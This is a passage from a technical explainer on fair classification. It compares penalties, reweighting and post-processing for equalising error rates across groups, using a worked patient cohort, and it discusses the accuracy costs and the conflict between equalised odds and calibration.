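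A later version by the same group counts the margin only for people whom the model misclassifies, which brings it closer to the real error rates. But this version is no longer convex, so its solver may miss the best answer. Bechavod and Ligett report that it has an accuracy of 0.661 on the COMPAS data, the same as their squared penalty, but an FNR gap of 0.11. The comparison is rough because they copied those figures from the original experiments, which started from a slightly different baseline and, by Bechavod and Ligett's account, tuned the method on the test data.

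### Equal means with unequal error rates

Equal mean scores don't ensure equal error rates. Suppose every ill patient in the first group scores 0.5, while in the second group half of the ill patients score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Both means are 0.5, so the penalty is zero. At a threshold of 0.4, the TPR is 1.0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. At a threshold of 0.6, it is 0 in the first group and still 0.5 in the second, so the first group is now worse off.

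The penalty can also push scores together when the decisions are already equal. If the ill patients score 0.6 in one group and 0.95 in the other, a threshold of 0.5 catches all of them, but the penalty still applies. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in mean scores can be close to zero while the gap in decisions is close to 1, and that no constant multiplier corrects the mismatch in general. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) uses a similar surrogate for demographic parity and warns that reducing it may not reduce the gap in actual decisions.

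Lohaus and colleagues found two more problems with using the gap in mean margin as a surrogate. First, adding the same constant to every margin leaves the gap unchanged but can greatly change who gets flagged, and with it the difference in error rates. Second, the surrogate had almost no effect on the unfairness of flexible models. When they trained a lightly regularised, non-linear model on 1,000 cases from the census data, tightening the fairness constraint did not change the model's real unfairness.

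A flexible model can change the mean margin by changing the margins of a few people. To raise the average margin of 100 ill patients by 1, it can raise the margin of a single patient by 100. If the model already flagged that patient, the TPR doesn't change. A simple linear model has less freedom to do this, since its parameters affect everyone's margin. That probably helps explain why Bechavod and Ligett had good results with five features and a linear model, and it is a reason not to expect the same from a large neural network.

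One repair is to build the decision threshold into the surrogate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces each score r with a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold t:

soft flag = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − t) / τ))

This is close to 1 well above the threshold and close to 0 well below it, and a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. In the example above, where the threshold is 0.4 and the true TPR gap is 0.5, the mean soft flags differ by 0.38 if τ is 0.05 and by 0.49 if τ is 0.02. But a steeper curve has a slope of nearly zero for patients far from the threshold, so training can change only the scores of patients close to it.

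The designer also has to fix the threshold before training, which is a problem if hospitals will use the score at different thresholds. Penalising the gap in mean scores doesn't require a threshold, but for the same reason it guarantees little about the difference in error rates between groups at any particular threshold.

### Comparing whole distributions

Equalised odds for scores concerns whole distributions, not only their means. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing pairs of patients. It needs a similarity function k, which is typically 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the ill patients, the squared MMD is

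average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between the groups

If the distributions match, pairs from different groups are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, and the total is zero. In the example with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, a bell-shaped similarity function with a width of 0.2 gives 1 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.23, even though the gap in means is zero. If k is the product of the two scores, the formula reduces to the simplest surrogate, the squared gap in means.

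An MMD penalty adds one such term for ill patients and another for well patients. It requires many more comparisons (the cohort's 1,600 well patients alone form about 1.3 million pairs), and someone has to choose the width. The measure detects little beyond differences in means if the width is too large, and nearly every pair looks dissimilar if it is too small.

Another approach trains a second model, called the adversary, to predict each patient's group from the score and the true outcome. The two models train together. The adversary's parameters change to lower its own log loss, while the main model's parameters change to lower

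its own log loss − λ × the adversary's log loss

The adversary needs the true outcome because the groups have different base rates. In the cohort, it can predict a patient's group correctly 60% of the time from illness alone, by choosing group B for ill patients and group A for well ones. Adding the model's decision raises that to 62.5%, because most false alarms are in group B, and the model is penalised only for this increase.

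Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, criticises adversarial training as unstable and dependent on the adversary's strength. A weak adversary may fail to predict the group even though the scores reveal it. Xu instead penalises conditional mutual information, which measures how much the decision reveals about the group once the outcome is known. It is zero exactly when equalised odds holds, and equals the largest improvement in log loss that any adversary could get from seeing the decision.

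For yes-or-no outcomes and a few groups, conditional mutual information can be calculated directly from the counts, without a second model. In the cohort it is about 0.012, and it would be 0.66 if the decision and the outcome together always revealed the group. The value seems small for a model with a TPR gap of 0.20, which shows how hard the measure is to interpret in terms of patients. In tests on five datasets, including COMPAS, Xu's penalty reduced violations substantially and compared well with established methods, often outperforming them when the permitted violation was small.

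### Reweighting patients

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) avoids a surrogate for the fairness term by turning the problem into ordinary training with weighted patients. Each group's TPR and FPR must be within a chosen tolerance of the overall TPR and FPR, respectively. In the cohort, the overall TPR is 0.75, so group A is 0.15 below it and group B is 0.05 above.

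Each requirement has a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the model violates the requirement. For fixed prices, minimising the error rate plus the priced violations is the same as minimising a weighted count of errors. With a price of v on group A's shortfall in TPR, the weight on each ill patient is

group A: 1 + v × (1/0.05 − 1/0.20) = 1 + 15v

group B: 1 − v × (1/0.20) = 1 − 5v

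The 0.05 is the share of all patients who are ill and in group A, and the 0.20 is the share who are ill. With a multiplier of 0.02, missing an ill patient adds 1.3 to the loss in group A and 0.9 in group B. The total weight of the 400 ill patients is still 400. Multipliers on the FPR change the weights of well patients in the same way, so a false alarm adds more to the loss in group B than in group A.

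Any training method that accepts weights can then fit a model. The algorithm measures the model's error rates, raises the penalties for violated requirements, trains again and repeats. The final classifier combines all the models trained along the way by picking one at random for each patient and using its decision.

At a penalty coefficient of 0.20, the weight on ill patients in group B reaches zero. Above that it would be negative, so the algorithm switches their labels and trains the model not to flag them. A coefficient that high may never arise in practice, but the example shows that the algorithm treats missing more ill patients in one group and finding more in the other as equally valid ways to equalise the rates.

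Unlike post-processing, the method needs the protected attribute only during training. It also comes with a guarantee for new patients, but the guarantee is weaker for small groups because the uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The uncertainty is three times as large for group A's 100 ill patients as for its 900 well patients.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with logistic regression and decision trees. It greatly reduced the gaps with little extra error on most datasets, but error rose more on Dutch census data. To avoid random decisions, one can instead train a model for each point on a grid of penalty weights and pick the best. That works for two groups, where equalised odds requires a two-dimensional grid, but four groups require six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

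### Constraints, penalties and signed gaps

A constraint sets the largest gap allowed, while a penalty sets how much weight fairness gets relative to accuracy. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, point out that every penalised problem has a constrained counterpart with the same solution, but that the two suit different situations. A regulator could sensibly require a TPR gap below 0.05, but requiring a λ of 3 would make little sense, because the same λ can produce very different gaps on different data, or even on the same data if the log loss is summed instead of averaged. Penalties are easier to train with because standard optimisers can handle them, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues describe many constrained methods as unstable and slow.

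Their own penalty, designed for a model of kidney disease, uses a signed gap. For each group of concern it adds

λ × group size × (mean score of ill patients in the reference group − mean score of ill patients in this group)

The term uses the signed gap, without a square or absolute value, so it becomes negative once the group's mean exceeds the reference group's, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. At an extremely large λ, the loss is lowest when everyone in the reference group scores 0 and everyone in the other groups scores 1. Too large a weight can therefore reverse the inequality, whereas with an absolute gap it gives poor predictions.

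Signed gaps have advantages that may justify the risk. They are linear in the scores, so Nakamoto and colleagues can use the same conversion to weighted patients as Agarwal and colleagues. Signed gaps also make exact equality easier to find. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, the real gap changes continuously as λ increases. If the gap favours one group at λ = 0 and the other at λ = 1, it must be zero at some λ in between. Their method, SearchFair, finds that point by halving the interval ten times. In their tests, it came very close to a zero gap on all six datasets, and only one other method did as well.

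Other users have to choose λ by trial and error. A typical procedure trains a model at each of many weights and compares real error rates on data that the model hasn't seen. Nakamoto and colleagues automate it with random draws of λ, a separate value for each group, and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the test set. They choose the weights with the lowest value of

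α × (remaining share of the original gap) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost / most accuracy that could reasonably be lost)

The most accuracy a model could reasonably lose here is the drop from the unpenalised model's accuracy to 50%. The cohort's model has an accuracy of 0.835 and a TPR gap of 0.20. At α = 0.5, a penalised model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05 would have a value of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.035/0.335) = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for the original model. Choosing α is still a value judgement, but the procedure puts it on a scale that means roughly the same thing from one dataset to the next.

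### Small groups and small batches

Large models train on small random batches of patients, and computing the penalty requires enough ill and healthy patients from each group in every batch. On average, a batch of 64 from the cohort contains about three ill patients from group A and ten from group B. About 4% of batches contain no ill patients from group A, which leaves the gap in true positive rates undefined.

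The other batches give very noisy estimates. If the scores of ill patients have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, the gap in a typical batch has a standard error of about 0.20, nearly as large as the true gap of 0.21. Squaring makes this worse, because

average squared gap in a batch = (true gap)² + (standard error)²

The noise adds about 0.039 to a true value of 0.044. Even a model with no gap would incur a penalty, and squeezing everyone's scores together can reduce it, which makes the model less informative but no fairer. An absolute gap has the same bias, but a signed gap does not, because positive and negative errors cancel over many batches. Engineers can reduce the noise with larger batches, or by drawing a fixed number of ill and well patients from each group.

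Better batches don't help if the whole dataset contains few members of a group. In simulations by Nakamoto and colleagues, when every group was small, results varied more from run to run and accuracy fell more for each point of reduction in the average gap. At α = 0.5, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points and the gap by 8 when the groups were of moderate size, but both fell by 7 points when all the groups were small.

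*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* addresses this problem with a penalty called SAFER, which is meant for narrow groups such as older women of one ethnicity. Ordinary penalties treat every observed gap as real, so training sacrifices accuracy to remove gaps that are only chance. SAFER mostly penalises the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain:

penalty ≈ the excess of |gap| over 1.96 × standard error

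The 95% confidence interval for the cohort's TPR gap runs from 0.09 to 0.31, so a measure of this kind would count only about 0.09 of the observed 0.20. SAFER treats the standard error as fixed during each training step, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the estimate less certain instead of shrinking the gap. On three benchmark datasets with many small groups, the method achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than existing penalties.

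The drawback is that a real gap in a small group is penalised less than the same gap in a large one, because there is less evidence for it. Some designers instead focus on whichever group is worst off, as in the margin penalty of *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026).

### How a penalty changes the best decision

An ordinary regulariser mainly helps a model get closer to the best predictions on new data, but a fairness penalty can change which decisions count as best. Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, studies when this happens. Property elicitation is the theory of which feature of a probability distribution a model learns to report under a given loss function. Under squared error, for example, it reports the mean.

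Finocchiaro proved that, under mild conditions, a non-constant penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged for every possible population only if minimising the penalty alone would lead to the same decisions as minimising the loss. Common penalties on gaps between groups fail this test. For example, a model that flags nobody has no gap, so it minimises the penalty however many people are ill.

The smallest example is a population of two people from different groups, with a 30% and a 60% chance of illness. With one person in each group, the gap in flag rates is 1 if the model flags only one of them and 0 otherwise. The objective is

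(1 − λ) × expected error rate + λ × gap

The expected error rate is 0.35 if the model flags only the second person, 0.45 if it flags neither and 0.55 if it flags both. Flagging only the second person is best without a penalty, but flagging neither is best once λ exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. The second person then loses a flag that was more likely right than wrong, and the first gains nothing, so this is levelling down. It is the true minimum of the objective, so it doesn't come from a failure of training or of a surrogate.

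In other populations a penalty changes little. In German lending data, Finocchiaro found that 73% of borrowers aged 25 or over had the positive outcome, against 58% of younger ones. Both figures are above half, so the best decision for a typical member of each group is the same with or without a penalty. The penalised models were not significantly fairer than the ordinary one, whatever the weight of the penalty.

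Song and colleagues give a formula for the best decisions under a signed penalty on the TPR gap. If the model knows each patient's group, the best rule is a separate threshold for each group, applied to the true probability of illness. Suppose the cohort's original threshold is t, and the penalty is w times group B's TPR minus group A's. The new thresholds are

group A: t / (1 + w/0.05)

group B: t / (1 − w/0.15)

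where 0.05 and 0.15 are the shares of all patients who are ill and belong to each group. With t = 20% and w = 0.01, the threshold falls to 16.7% in group A and rises to 21.4% in group B. So an ideal model trained with this penalty makes the same kind of decision as a post-processed one with group thresholds.

A model trained on a surrogate may not reach this rule, even with unlimited data. Song and colleagues derive conditions under which it does, which depend on how the surrogates for accuracy and fairness combine as well as on whether each is sound alone. They confirm that suitably matched versions of several common losses, including the logistic loss, meet these conditions. Their results cover demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not penalties on both error rates at once.

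If the model's inputs don't include the patient's group, the threshold depends on how likely an ill patient with the same record is to belong to each group. With the same penalty, if three quarters of the ill patients with a given record belong to group A, the threshold for that record is 17.6%. This threshold applies to everyone with that record, including patients in group B. Patients in group A whose records are more typical of group B have a higher threshold.

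## What equal error rates cost in accuracy

Imposing equal error rates usually lowers accuracy because it rules out some decisions that would otherwise have been the best available. The loss depends mainly on how far apart the groups' ROC curves are and on whether the correction can use risk scores or only yes-or-no decisions.

### The lowest curve

With randomised thresholds, groups can share any point below all of their ROC curves, but none above the lowest curve. If one group's curve reaches a TPR of 0.80 at an FPR of 0.20 and another's reaches 0.65, the highest TPR they can share at that FPR is 0.65. Taking the lowest curve at every FPR gives a new curve, which Hardt and colleagues point out is in effect the ROC curve of the best predictor with equal error rates.

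If the curves cross, one group sets the limit at low false positive rates and another at high ones. Adding more groups can lower the shared curve but never raise it. The group with the lowest curve keeps all the accuracy its data allow, though its balance of errors may change, while the other groups lose some accuracy. For example, if a hospital's records predict illness well for women and badly for men, a model that satisfies equalised odds must predict it badly for both.

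The best point on the lowest curve depends on how bad each type of error is. In the cohort, each one-point increase in FPR means 16 more false alarms, and each one-point increase in TPR means four more ill patients found. If both errors are equally bad, moving up the curve is worthwhile only while the TPR rises more than four times as fast as the FPR.

### The cohort's errors

With yes-or-no decisions, the lowest ROC curve in the cohort has a slope of exactly 4 up to the point that the randomised correction uses. The correction therefore has the same raw accuracy as flagging nobody.

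The table compares both rules with the original model and with the group thresholds a hospital could use if both groups' scores had the same ROC curve.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a missed case counts as four false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 230 | 330 | 630 |
| Equal rates by randomised correction | 150 | 250 | 400 | 850 |
| Equal rates by group thresholds | 80 | 320 | 400 | 640 |
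| Flag nobody | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1,600 |

The randomised correction misses 50 more ill patients than the original model, because group B loses 52.5 detected cases and group A gains only 2.5. It also raises 20 more false alarms. Accuracy falls from 83.5% to 80%.

The corrected model does better than flagging nobody once a missed case counts for more than a false alarm. If a missed case counts for four false alarms, the corrected model's weighted error total is about half that of flagging nobody, but still 35% higher than the original model's. With group thresholds, the total is only 2% higher than the original's, and fewer ill patients are missed. Flagging nobody, the corrected model and group thresholds all have the same raw accuracy, since each makes 400 errors.

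The number of extra errors that come from equalising error rates also depends on the baseline. In group A, the original model makes 130 errors, while flagging nobody would make only 100. The most accurate rule that can be derived from the model's decisions therefore follows the model in group B and flags nobody in group A, for a total of 300 errors. Equal error rates add 100 errors compared with that rule, but 70 compared with the original model. Few hospitals would want the more accurate rule, however, because it misses every ill patient in group A.

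### Credit scores

Hardt and colleagues calculated what equal error rates would cost a lender, using a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and black.

The hypothetical lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Lending to someone who defaults therefore costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid (82/18). Hardt and colleagues worked out the most profitable lending rule under each standard of fairness.

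| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs the lender 19.8% of its profit, nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The score predicts default more accurately for white applicants than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that extra accuracy to turn down white applicants who would default. Under equalised odds, it has to treat every group as if the score were only as accurate as it is for the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. The lender also lends more cautiously, so people who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan, whatever their race.

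The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. At the 620 cut-off, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between the standards more clearly. A real lender would have different costs.

### When the cost is small

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, study the smallest loss of accuracy needed to reach each level of fairness. Their analysis covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not the requirement that both error rates be equal across groups. When fairness is measured as the difference between two groups' rates, the loss is convex in that difference, so the first reductions in the gap reduce accuracy the least.

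They also prove that the cost depends on how far the affected people's risks are from the decision threshold. Changing one person's decision costs

|risk − threshold|

in units where a false alarm costs the threshold and a missed case costs one minus the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, these are 0.2 and 0.8, so a missed case is four times as bad. Flagging a patient with an 18% risk costs 0.02, or a tenth of a false alarm.

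The same arithmetic shows why the cohort's randomised correction leads to such a large loss. Unflagged patients in group A have an average risk of 4.7%, so each random flag there adds a loss equal to about three quarters of a false alarm. Flagged patients in group B have an average risk of 63%, and each flag removed at random adds a loss equal to more than two false alarms. A small change to a threshold affects only patients close to it, for whom flagging and not flagging were almost equally good choices.

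The loss of accuracy also depends on how closely the outcome and the protected attribute are aligned. If the features that predict illness reveal little about a patient's group, the most accurate model is already nearly fair, and a constraint it already meets does not reduce its accuracy. Equalising error rates means discarding useful information when the same features indicate both illness and group. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature, where people above one cut-off have the outcome and people above another belong to the protected group. As the cut-offs move apart, the model can meet stricter requirements without losing accuracy.

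Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that the best possible trade-off is the same whether engineers change the data, the training or the finished model. For a single measure of unfairness, such as the TPR gap, every optimal rule applies a fixed threshold to the true probability in each group. In one of their examples, a training method without access to the protected attribute still applied different thresholds to the groups, which is possible if other features reveal group membership.

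An organisation can estimate this limit from the distribution of risk in each group and check how close its model comes. But the theorem does not cover equalised odds, which restricts two gaps at once and may require making some decisions at random. For some other measures of fairness, the optimal rule can select people with low probabilities ahead of people with high ones.

### Training a fair model or correcting an unfair one

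Even if training and post-processing have the same theoretical limit, one may get closer to it than the other. In the example by Woodworth and colleagues where post-processing fails, the group label predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature does. Bechavod and Ligett simulated a version of this set-up in which the group label matches the outcome for 90% of people and the other feature matches it for 80%.

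The most accurate yes-or-no model, which uses only the label, is then wrong 10% of the time. The fair model, which uses only the other feature, is wrong 20% of the time. Post-processing the label-only decisions raises the error rate to 50%.

The result is different if post-processing starts from the underlying risk score. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities of the outcome:

| Group label | Other feature | Probability of the outcome |
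|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

A common threshold of 0.5 flags everyone with label 1 and no one with label 0, which reproduces the unfair model. But a threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second flags exactly the people who have the other feature. This gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, so the error rate is 20%, the same as the fair model's. The jump to 50% comes from discarding the score before making the correction.

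Even in this example, requiring equal error rates doubles the overall error rate, from 10% to 20%. Group and outcome are very closely aligned, so a fair predictor has to ignore its most informative input.

Training must also produce a score good enough to correct. Woodworth and colleagues note that post-processing is safe after minimising the squared loss, or any other strictly convex loss, if the model's form is unrestricted. It can fail after minimising the hinge loss, which is normally used to train support vector machines, because the resulting score may not preserve the probabilities.

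Even with squared loss, post-processing can fail if the model can use only one feature, or if the designer limits the total size of its coefficients, much as an ordinary regulariser does. The loss of accuracy can be small, however. With the same numbers as above, the fair model's squared error is at most 0.16 in the single-feature case and at most 0.2425 with limited coefficients, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

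Their remedy combines both approaches. Engineers train a model on half the data under a limit on the gaps, then use the other half to correct the remaining gaps. If the trained model has gaps of at most g, removing them completely adds at most g to its error rate. In the cohort, the larger gap is 0.20, and the correction raises the error rate by only 0.035. The second step helps because a complex model can meet the limit on its training data but exceed it on new people, while a correction with four adjustable numbers is unlikely to overfit.

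Combining the methods has been less helpful in practice. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* includes a test on two tabular datasets that reduced violations of equalised odds during training and then post-processed the result. The combination generally performed better than one method alone and worse than the other.

Woodworth and colleagues also proved that finding the best fair model can be impractical even when one exists. In the worst case, it takes exponential time to find a model with error-rate gaps below 1/8 and a hinge loss within 1/8 of the lowest that any fair linear model can achieve. The proof assumes that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard.

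The proof uses a prediction problem already known to be hard as one of the two groups. The other group has only two possible records, with probabilities chosen so that a model with equal error rates must also predict well in the hard group. A fast method of fair training would therefore solve the original problem too. But minimising errors is hard in the worst case even without a fairness constraint, and engineers routinely get good results with surrogates. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it gives little indication of how hard fair training is on typical medical data.

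For tractable cases, Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker standard called equalised correlations:

cov(score, group) × var(outcome) = cov(score, outcome) × cov(outcome, group)

Here cov is covariance and var is variance. Under this standard, the score can vary with group only as much as its relationship with the outcome implies. For linear models trained with squared loss, correcting the best model after training works exactly as well as imposing the standard during training. But the standard is equivalent to equalised odds only in special cases, such as when all the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

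### Tests on real data

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such counterexamples matter on real data. They combined four ordinary learning methods with five fairness methods and trained 50 versions of each of the 20 combinations, with randomly chosen settings. This gave 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios, or 11,000 in total. In the main tests, the protected attribute was race, with four groups, and they measured the violation as the largest gap in TPR or FPR between any two groups.

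"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" attributes earlier reports that post-processing performed badly to two mistakes. Researchers compared methods that started from models of different quality, and they often required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave a gap. Leaving a gap preserves accuracy, so the comparison favoured the other methods.

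Once Cruz and Hardt removed both differences, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative. That model's accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across the five census tasks. When it predicted income, its equalised odds violation was 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 in a separate test with only black and white people, and post-processing did best in both cases.

Methods that alter the data before training did worst. The reweighting method of Agarwal and colleagues was among the best of the alternatives, but took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it started from. Some fairness methods produced models more accurate on new data than the ordinary ones. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may explain this.

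Post-processing benefits in this comparison from having each patient's group at the time of the decision, which it needs to apply group thresholds. If the law forbids a hospital from using that information, or its records don't contain it, a model trained with a penalty may be the only option, even if it is less accurate.

Later tests support post-processing for yes-or-no decisions. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's software. On US data about public health insurance, post-processing kept violations of demographic parity between two groups very small and matched the uncorrected model's accuracy of about 79%.

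The ranking reversed when they evaluated scores. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.81. Under equal opportunity, post-processing reduced it to about 0.69, while one penalty method kept it at 0.81. Post-processing lost this much even when the permitted violation was as large as the uncorrected model's. The loss therefore comes largely from replacing scores with decisions, which don't rank people who receive the same decision. A doctor who wants to see a patient's estimated risk has a good reason to prefer a penalty.

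*Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports a similar advantage for post-processing on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones while limiting what they reveal about any individual. Post-processing reduced bias the most for a given level of performance, and did so more reliably than methods applied before or during training. The equalised-odds version behaved consistently across levels of privacy protection, but a variant designed to preserve calibration as well was less dependable.

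### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

All these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a constraint that lowers measured accuracy can raise true accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when this happens. They assume that only the disadvantaged group's records are biased, that both groups truly have the same base rate, and that the best possible model has the same error rate in both, with errors spread evenly over the kinds of people it flags and the kinds it doesn't.

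One form of bias is under-representation, where people with the outcome are missing from the data. Suppose the best model would flag 900 people in the disadvantaged group, of whom 600 are ill and 300 are well. If two thirds of these ill people are missing from the data, 200 ill people and 300 well people remain. Ordinary training then favours a model that flags none of them, because that gives 200 recorded errors instead of 300.

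Equal opportunity can prevent this. The missing people are a random selection of the ill, so the best model still has the same TPR in both groups. Under the constraint, a model that flags nobody in the disadvantaged group would have to flag nobody in the other group either. If the other group is twice as large, the best model flags 1,800 people there, 1,200 of them ill and 600 well. Not flagging them would add a net 600 errors, far more than the 100 saved in the disadvantaged group. The constrained model with the fewest recorded errors is therefore the best model.

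In general, equal opportunity recovers the best model from this kind of bias if

(1 − r) × (1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e) × β − e] > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, e is the best model's error rate, and β is the share of that group's ill people who remain in the data. In the example, r, e and β are all one third, and the left side is 0.185. Equalised odds works under the same condition, since the well people in the data are unaffected and the best model's FPRs still match.

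With labelling bias, by contrast, the ill people are in the dataset, but some of them are recorded as healthy. Suppose doctors failed to diagnose 40 of the 100 ill patients in the cohort's group A and none in group B. A perfect model would flag all 100 ill patients in group A, including the 60 recorded as ill, so its recorded TPR would be 100% in both groups. But it would also flag 40 of the 940 patients recorded as healthy, giving a recorded FPR of 4.3% in group A and zero in group B. The perfect model would therefore fail equalised odds, and to satisfy the constraint, an engineer would have to make it miss ill patients in group A or raise false alarms in group B.

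Blum and Stangl compare these standards with reweighting, which gives the disadvantaged group's recorded positive cases more weight until the proportions match. The table shows whether each approach can recover the best model with enough data. The results for the fairness standards also assume conditions like the one above.

| | Under-representation | Labelling bias | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
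| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Equal opportunity works for any amount of either bias short of total if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

It depends, however, on which patients have incorrect records. Blum and Stangl assume that the errors occur at random among ill people. If doctors mostly overlook mild cases in group A, the recorded cases will be unusually severe and easy to detect. The best model's recorded TPR is then too high in group A, and matching the recorded rates would move the model away from the best decisions.

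Errors in the opposite direction distort the TPR. If the police arrest some innocent people in one group, the recorded positives include people without the true outcome. If those arrests are random, the recorded negatives are still a fair sample, so by the same logic the FPR would be the safer rate to equalise.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result on equal opportunity to any population and any class of models. The extension requires that the most accurate model be fair and robust on the true data, and that the amount of bias meet certain conditions. The biased records can't show whether these requirements are met. For example, a hospital that records illness in 10% of one group and 30% of another can't tell from those figures alone whether the first group is healthier or whether doctors miss more of its illness.

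Defrance and colleagues had a rare dataset with two sets of labels for 856 school students, their actual results and human judges' predictions of those results. They assume that the predictions are far more biased than the results. They trained models on the human predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against those predictions, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off on the human predictions did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and the main results in *ABCFair* concern demographic parity and equal opportunity, so they don't test Blum and Stangl's warning about equalised odds.

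## Why equalised odds conflicts with calibration

Equalising error rates across groups usually makes a risk score less accurate and uncalibrated within groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can have both equal error rates and calibration within groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the score is always right. Their theorem holds even when equalised odds is relaxed to require only that ill people have the same average score in each group, and that well people do too.

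### The proof

Suppose that ill people have an average score of x in both groups, and well people an average score of y. In a group of N people with base rate p, the scores add up to

N × p × x + N × (1 − p) × y

If the score is calibrated within the group, a share r of the people with score r are ill, so their scores add up to the number of ill people among them. The scores of the whole group therefore add up to its number of ill people, N × p. Setting the two totals equal and rearranging gives

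p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

The left side is the odds of illness, which are 1/9 in the cohort's group A and 3/7 in group B. The right side is the same in both groups because x and y are, so the equation can't hold for both. Equalised odds and calibration can therefore both hold only if x = 1, where the division isn't allowed. Then y must be 0, so every ill person scores 1 and every well person scores 0.

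The average scores given earlier for the cohort satisfy the equation in each group, since 0.07 / (1 − 0.37) = 1/9 and 0.18 / (1 − 0.58) = 3/7. They satisfy it in both groups only because they differ between the groups.

The proof applies to any scores, whether they come from a logistic regression, a neural network or a doctor, and with or without access to the protected attribute. Better data can reduce the conflict but can't remove it unless the records are enough to tell exactly who is ill.

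The proof also uses only one part of calibration, that the average score in each group equals the base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) credits Stewart and colleagues with a version that assumes even less. Suppose the average score is too high by the same amount c in both groups, so that p × x + (1 − p) × y = p + c. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes c and leaves x − y = 1, which again means perfect prediction. Overestimating everyone's risk by five percentage points therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

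The conflict remains even if calibration requires only that people with the same score fall ill at the same rate in both groups. Replacing each score with that rate would produce a calibrated score. Because the replacement is the same in both groups, the new score would still satisfy equalised odds, so the theorem would apply to it.

Equal base rates make it possible for a score to satisfy both calibration and equalised odds, but don't guarantee it. If both groups had a base rate of 20%, giving everyone a score of 0.20 would satisfy both conditions but wouldn't distinguish ill people from healthy ones. A more informative score would still fail equalised odds if it predicted illness better in one group than in the other.

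### What a successful penalty does

The penalty on gaps in mean score is zero exactly when x and y are the same in both groups. So if base rates differ, an imperfect model with zero penalty must be miscalibrated in at least one group.

Suppose a heavy penalty brings the average score of the cohort's ill patients to 0.50 in both groups, and that of its well patients to 0.125. The average over all 2,000 patients is still 0.20, which matches the overall base rate. But the scores now imply 162.5 ill patients in group A, where there are 100, and 237.5 in group B, where there are 300. The difference between the groups' average scores is

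(0.30 − 0.10) × (x − y) = 0.20 × 0.375 = 0.075

when the true difference in risk is 0.20. Since x − y is below 1 for any imperfect model, equal averages always understate the difference between the groups. The score overestimates risk in the group with the lower base rate, underestimates it in the other, or does both, and a fixed treatment threshold then selects the wrong numbers of patients.

A hospital could recalibrate the penalised score separately in each group, but that would bring back the gaps the penalty had closed. A moderate penalty weight closes the gaps only partly, and the model is usually still somewhat miscalibrated.

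### Flags instead of scores

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the corresponding conflict for yes-or-no decisions. A group of N people has N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, by the definition of PPV. Equating the two expressions and solving for the FPR gives

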